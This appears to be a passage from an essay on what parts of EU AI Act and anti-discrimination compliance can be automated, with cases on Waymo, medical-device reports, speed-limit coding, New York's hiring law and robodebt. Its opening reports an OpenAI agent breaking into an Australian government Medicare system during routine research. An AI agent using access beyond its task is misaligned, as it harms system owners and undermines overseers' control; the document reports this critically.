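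The government was also slow, and news of OpenAI's email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also finds that the government's own procedures were designed for malicious attacks, not for novel incidents like this one. It recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting with time limits, including for misaligned behaviour, so a report might be due even if no data leaked.

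Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". These statements are compatible because an agent that breaks into a government system while doing routine research has a dangerous fault, even if it finds little of value there. Defining an incident only by the damage done would miss such faults.

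### Waymo: a good average and a dangerous fault

The robotaxi company Waymo has strong evidence that its cars are safe on average. In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

That month, California nevertheless banned Waymo's cars from freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of them had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. On Highway 280, a driver filmed a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite earlier corrective action. Waymo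 says the incidents near the Highway 101 site caused no collisions or injuries.

The average and the ban are consistent because the average counts only injury crashes and covers all miles driven. An incursion without a collision is not counted, however close the car came to a road worker. Even a fault that does cause injuries can have little effect on the average if the situation is rare. Suppose that 0.1% of Waymo's miles pass through construction zones, and that its cars cause ten times as many injury crashes per mile there as human drivers. If the rate elsewhere is 17% of the human rate, the overall rate is 0.999 × 17% + 0.001 × 1,000%, or about 18%. The company would still report 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and repairing the fault would improve the figure by only about one percentage point.

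A reasonable argument against the ban is that passengers who switch to ordinary taxis may face a higher risk, if Waymo's cars are also much safer than human drivers on freeways. An average across all roads does not establish that they are, because much of the evidence may come from city streets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas. The DMV restricted the freeway service, which had the known fault, and left the city service running. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) states that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

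Waymo went further than the order and stopped freeway rides nationwide. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California. In November, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company had also issued two recalls, one with no repair available yet. US law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with a safety-related defect, even if they are safer than average.

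Similarly, under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall covers systems that deployers already have and, for software, can mean disabling them. The duty to act does not depend on harm, so the CV-screening company would have to repair its program even if its lawyers concluded that no serious incident had occurred.

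Reporting under Article 73 has a higher threshold, because the incident must already have led to one of the four results. The US rules for medical devices also cover some near misses. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). A similar rule for cars would probably cover driving into a construction zone, even if nobody was hurt.

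### How complete compulsory reports are

Those US rules also provide some of the best evidence on what compulsory reporting achieves. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in the Food and Drug Administration's database to a set of 823 medical devices that use AI. They found that much of the basic information was missing from the reports.

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices generally |
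|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| When it happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Without the place and date, an investigator can't match a report to a hospital's logs or find out which software version was running. Some manufacturers tried to learn more, but users did not respond or refused to help. Automatic logs could supply dates and versions, but not an account of what happened to the patient.

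More than 98% of the reports on AI devices concerned fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Those few products aren't necessarily the most dangerous, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate.

The classifications were unreliable too. Both reports filed as deaths came from the maker of a blood glucose monitor, and the text of each either described the death as unrelated to the device or gave no sign that the device was involved. About 91% of the reports were filed as malfunctions, a category designed for hardware. It doesn't clearly cover a program that works as designed but has become less accurate because the patients have changed, or one that performs worse for one ethnic group. A clinician who sees one patient at a time may not notice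 such a fault.

The study measured gaps in existing reports. It could not count unreported events, so the record is probably less complete than these figures suggest. It also covers only one country and one route to approval. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* searched several regulators' databases and found that the level of detail varied between countries and between reports. Its researchers tried to automate the analysis with language-processing software, but the results were not accurate enough, and the device codes did not identify which products used AI, so they had to screen reports by hand and work from samples.

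## Where legal judgement is still needed

Better forms and automatic logs could supply the dates and software versions that many incident reports lack. But a provider with complete records would still have to decide whether someone's rights were infringed or whether a remaining risk is acceptable, because people must apply the law's wording to each case.

### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). A rule forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the clear cases the core of the word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this feature of general rules "open texture".

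Hart gave two reasons why longer definitions reduce the doubt but can't remove it. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, such as a delivery robot on a footpath, and their aims are partly unsettled until such a case comes up. The council that wrote the park rule wanted peace and safety, but it never decided how much peace to give up for robots that bring medicine to people in the park. Whoever settles the case makes that choice, and a programmer who codes a list of forbidden vehicles makes it in advance for every later case, perhaps without noticing.

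Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied in the same year that even the core depends on a rule's purpose. Suppose veterans want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but the rule was hardly meant to keep it out. If Hart is right, a program can decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a person. If Fuller is right, the program will also decide some apparently clear cases wrongly, and it will not flag them. A person should therefore also review a sample of the cases that the program classifies as clear.

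Some areas of law need less interpretation than others. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for legislation, describes "computational law" as law with well-defined categories that generally requires no human judgement. Even there, errors occur because legal drafting differs so much from programming. Elsewhere, according to *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022), some ambiguity is necessary for applying the law properly to individual cases, and coding ambiguous law lets software developers build in their own interpretation.

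### Four terms in the AI Act

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and what is appropriate depends on how people use the output. Suppose the CV-screening program agrees with experienced recruiters 90% of the time. That may be enough if recruiters read every application and use the ranking only to decide where to start, but the same program with the same measured agreement may not be accurate enough if the employer rejects the bottom half unread.

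Under Article 9, the provider must reduce risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable". Companies often score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiply the scores and accept any result below, say, 10. Software can enforce that limit, but multiplying the scores already involves a value judgement, because it treats a frequent, minor harm (4 × 2) as equal to a rarer, graver one (2 × 4). The company is also accepting a risk that the applicant bears.

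The "intended purpose" of a system depends on the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If the instructions tell recruiters to read every application but an advertisement says they need only read the top ten, a program can find both sentences, but a person has to decide what use the company really intends. A mistake here affects other checks, because the purpose also determines which test data are representative and whether a later change is a substantial modification.

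Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. Recruiters who notice 14 of 20 deliberately wrong rankings might not meet that standard if all six missed cases involve applicants with foreign qualifications, but they might if the missed errors were trivial and a second recruiter would have caught them.

One way to handle such terms is for software to present questions instead of verdicts. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) turn Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist of questions for recruitment systems, developed with the AI and compliance teams of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The questions help a provider collect evidence and explain its choices. The method still depends on who answers, and the paper leaves quantitative evaluation to future work.

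### One speed limit, 52 programs

A rule that contains a number looks much easier to code. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013) by asking 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. Speeding is a good test because it is a strict-liability offence, which means the driver's intentions don't matter (Practical Ethics, *Strict-ish liability?*), so a program apparently only has to compare the car's speed with the limit.

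Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes an experiment in which computer science students at the US military academy at West Point wrote programs to apply speed limits to a car's recorded speed. They worked separately and had two weeks. They used sensor data from an hour-long commute and a second dataset of the speed limits along the route. One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. A third received a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

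For the same journey, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the speed limit. Programs that followed the letter of the law tended to issue far more tickets than a police officer would. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) later wrote in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that a typical driver could get over 500 tickets on that hour-long journey, along a route with at most two police cars on any given day.

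In an invented example, the speed limit is 65 miles per hour, and five successive readings are 66, 67, 64, 66 and 71.

| Rule in the program | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading above the limit | 4 |
| One for each unbroken period above the limit | 2 |
| One for each reading more than 5 mph above the limit | 1 |
| One for each reading more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

The speed limit alone does not determine which rule is right. Lawmakers did not need to define precisely what counted as a single offence when an officer saw each car once and could overlook small excesses. A practical argument for some tolerance is that the test car exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit.

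Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when researchers asked student programmers whether they would want to drive under their own programs, all said no except one, who wanted a secret exemption. The students had no legal training, so professionals might do better. But the experiment suggests that someone with the authority to make rules should decide details that look technical.

Even legally trained people can code the same law differently. In *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023), three of them separately coded parts of Australia's Copyright Act. In the first week, their code was on average 4.27% similar. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on key legal terms, and similarity rose to 57.64%. The comparison is imperfect because the group coded different sections in the second week, and part of the rise probably reflects shared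 names for the same ideas. People can also agree on a wrong reading. A common specification should still make automated checks more consistent, and a court or regulator can correct one specification more easily than 52 private ones.

### Fairness under EU law

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) compares EU discrimination law with the statistical tests engineers use for fairness. Much of its argument concerns indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

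A judge has to make several decisions before a ratio can settle a discrimination case. The judge must first choose whom to compare, such as all applicants, only qualified ones, or also people whom the job advertisement discouraged from applying. The judge must then decide how large a disadvantage has to be, what evidence proves it, and whether the employer can justify it. According to Wachter and colleagues, EU law deliberately leaves these choices to the courts, an approach they call "contextual equality". They conclude that the law depends too much on context and judicial interpretation to be automated.

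The *Seymour-Smith* case shows how much this leaves to judgement. A British rule allowed only employees with two years' service to claim for unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The Court of Justice held in 1999 that this did not appear to be a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap could also count if it persisted for a long time. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords decided that the gap did count, but accepted the government's justification for the rule. The rule would have passed a four-fifths test applied to the proportions who met the condition (a ratio of 0.89) and failed one applied to the proportions who did not (0.73). The same reversal occurs in the German Credit data.

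Wachter and colleagues do not reject statistics. They propose a standard measure, conditional demographic disparity, as a common starting point for courts and companies. It asks whether a group makes up a larger share of the rejected applicants than of the successful ones, and repeats the comparison among applicants who are alike in some relevant respect. Suppose an employer uses the CV-screening program for two kinds of job:

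| Job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's share of rejected applicants | Women's share of shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 50 of 100 | 150 of 300 | 25% | 25% |
| Head office | 30 of 300 | 10 of 100 | 75% | 75% |
| Both together | 80 of 400 | 160 of 400 | 57% | 33% |

Overall, men are twice as likely as women to reach the shortlist, but within each job the rates are identical. The gap arises because more women applied for the jobs with fewer places. Comparing applicants for the same job seems reasonable. But an employer could get a similar result by comparing only people with equally long unbroken careers, and this might hide the disadvantage to mothers that the law is meant to address. The formula works with either factor, so a lawyer has to decide which comparison is legitimate.

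Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* that using some fairness metrics can create a prima facie case of discrimination. For instance, if a test for equal error rates counts any departure from past hiring decisions as an error, a program that perfectly copies the decisions of prejudiced recruiters will pass. They recommend metrics that do not treat the status quo as neutral, and offer a checklist for choosing among them.

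There are good objections to the claim in the 2020 paper's title. A company can automate the search for suspicious differences without automating the verdict, and the paper's own measure is designed to help with that search. Flexible standards also harm people, since a rejected applicant rarely sees the statistics needed to bring a claim, and a developer who learns only in court which gap was too large cannot correct it in time. Parliament and the Council could set a numerical trigger for investigation. That would make the first stage of a case more predictable, but a judge would still have to assess the employer's justification. The argument for human judgement is therefore much stronger for the verdict than for the monitoring before it.

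### New York's hiring law

New York City has tried a simpler approach. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most often selected group, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

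This calculation is easy, but it may measure the wrong thing. For tools that produce scores, the auditor counts the people in each group who score above the median. If 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women do, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 50, and 40 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates, which matters more to applicants, is 0.25.

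Deciding whether the law covers the tool is harder. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one of five equal factors is not covered. Each employer makes this assessment itself, and outsiders can't see how much weight recruiters actually give the score.

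*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits for 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates for 13 (3.3%). These figures don't show that the rest broke the law, since some may not use an automated hiring tool and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have concluded that they didn't have to publish.

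The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The responsible department received only two complaints about automated employment decision tools. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The city's 311 helpline also misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls. Better software for calculating ratios would have solved none of these problems, although a public register of the tools that employers use might have helped with several.

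### The case for more automation

The gap between one case and 17 is also an argument against relying on human reviewers. Two public bodies looked at the same companies and reached very different results, just as trained lawyers disagreed about the same compliance documents. Hartzog and colleagues, who criticise automated enforcement, accept that automation can make decisions more consistent and limit the harm from officials' biases. Human reviewers are also slow, and no legal team could read every new version of a system that changes weekly.

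Automation bias also weakens human review. Hartzog and colleagues cite the legal scholar Danielle Citron on studies showing that people rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. If an officer approves whatever the program recommends, the review adds delay without any benefit to the company.

Regulators can also remove much of the vagueness by deciding a question once for many cases. A speed limit does this for the duty to drive at a safe speed. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow argues that precise rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they are worthwhile when the same situation occurs often. By that reasoning, a minimum accuracy for CV screening could make sense because thousands of employers do similar work with similar programs. A single minimum for every system under Article 15 would not make sense, because the article covers uses as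 different as exam grading and border control.

A threshold cannot adapt to an unusual case, and it also gives companies a target. Suppose the CV-screening program shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 220 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.73, and a regulator sets the minimum at 0.80. The provider could find out why the program ranks women lower. It could also add 20 women whom recruiters will almost certainly reject at the next stage (240 ÷ 300), or remove 25 men (220 ÷ 275). Either shortcut would raise the ratio to exactly 0.80 without getting more women hired. Volkswagen went further by using software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them.

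Lawmakers can limit this damage by keeping the general duty alongside the numerical threshold. A motorist who drives at the legal limit in thick fog may still be guilty of careless driving. Similarly, a provider that reaches a ratio of 0.80 could avoid an automatic investigation, but an authority could still ask how it achieved that ratio. Regulators can also measure outcomes at several stages, such as shortlisting and hiring, to detect an improvement that appears in only one of them.

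Hartzog and colleagues propose more generally that an authority that automates one stage of enforcement should keep people involved at another. People should review the violations that software detects and hear appeals against the penalties it imposes. They worry partly that perfect enforcement would leave citizens no room for excusable or even justified breaches, such as speeding to a hospital. This concern is weaker when a company checks its own software, because detecting more faults takes away nobody's freedom. It is stronger for applicants whom the software rejects, who need a person to consider explanations that the program had no field for.

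### Who answers for a wrong check

Australia's "robodebt" system compared welfare recipients' records with other data and demanded repayment from people it identified as overpaid. According to Witt and colleagues, legal errors in its code led the government to raise hundreds of thousands of wrong debts, and a class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

The central error was spreading annual income evenly over the year, although benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight. Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The system would assign A$1,000 of income to every fortnight, including those without work, and flag the person for concealing earnings. The arithmetic was correct, so testing the code against its specification would not have revealed the error. Finding it required a lawyer to compare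 the specification with the statute.

Much as the government had to answer for its system, a provider under the AI Act assumes responsibility for its system's compliance when it signs the declaration of conformity (Article 47). A passing result from a compliance tool does not transfer that responsibility to the tool's maker, though the provider may be able to claim damages under its contract. Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Authorities consider negligence and the measures a company took when they set the amount, so careful checks may reduce a fine even if they fail to prevent the breach.

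An applicant who suffers discrimination will usually seek redress from the employer, which cannot defend itself merely by citing the provider's test results. Article 86 also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer. An employer that says only that the system passed its fairness check would not be explaining why it rejected the applicant.

A single check combines several people's work, so a company can easily lose track of who is responsible for it, as with the mismatched "gender" column in the German Credit example. Each control should therefore have a named owner who approves the whole chain of work, records the reasons, and reviews them when the law or the system's use changes.

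People also need a practical way to challenge the result. Automatic copyright takedowns, for example, often remove lawful videos. According to Robohub, the legal scholar Harry Surden discussed them at the conference where Hartzog and Conti presented the speed-limit experiment, and said that appealing should be as easy as the takedown itself. A hiring system would not meet that standard if it rejected thousands of applicants in a minute but a single complaint took months to resolve.

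### The main duties, divided by who can decide them

The third column of the table lists choices that people can make once for many cases. The last column lists questions that people can answer only after looking at the particular system and its use.

| Duty | What a program can check | What a person must set or interpret | What must be decided case by case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Whether each listed risk has a measure, an owner and a recent review | Scales for likelihood and severity | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
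| Data (Article 10) | File versions, missing values, each group's share | Relevant groups, metrics and reference population | Whether the data are representative enough for this use |
| Documentation (Articles 11 and 18) | Whether sections exist and versions match | The level of detail | Whether the file really demonstrates compliance |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Whether entries exist, are unaltered and are old enough to delete | Events, fields and storage periods | What a disputed entry proves |
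| Information for deployers (Article 13) | Whether declared figures match test results | What deployers need to know | Whether these users can interpret the output |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Override rates, review times, planted errors noticed | Who may override the system, and how to test them | Whether oversight is effective |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Whether a measured value meets a threshold | The metric and the threshold | Whether the level is appropriate |
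| Quality management (Article 17) | Whether staff completed the required steps on time | The procedures | Whether the procedures work in practice |
| Corrective action (Article 20) | Which versions and customers a fault affects | Criteria for an emergency stop | Whether the system breaches the Act, and which remedy is enough |
| New assessment after a change (Article 43) | Differences between two versions | Planned changes and their limits | Whether an unplanned change is substantial |
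| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Trends, missing data and alarms | What to measure and how often | Whether the system still complies |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Affected cases and days left before the deadline | Internal rules for raising an alert | Whether the incident is serious and the system probably caused it |
| Discrimination law | Selection rates and ratios | Groups and factors to compare | Whether there is a disadvantage, and whether it is justified |
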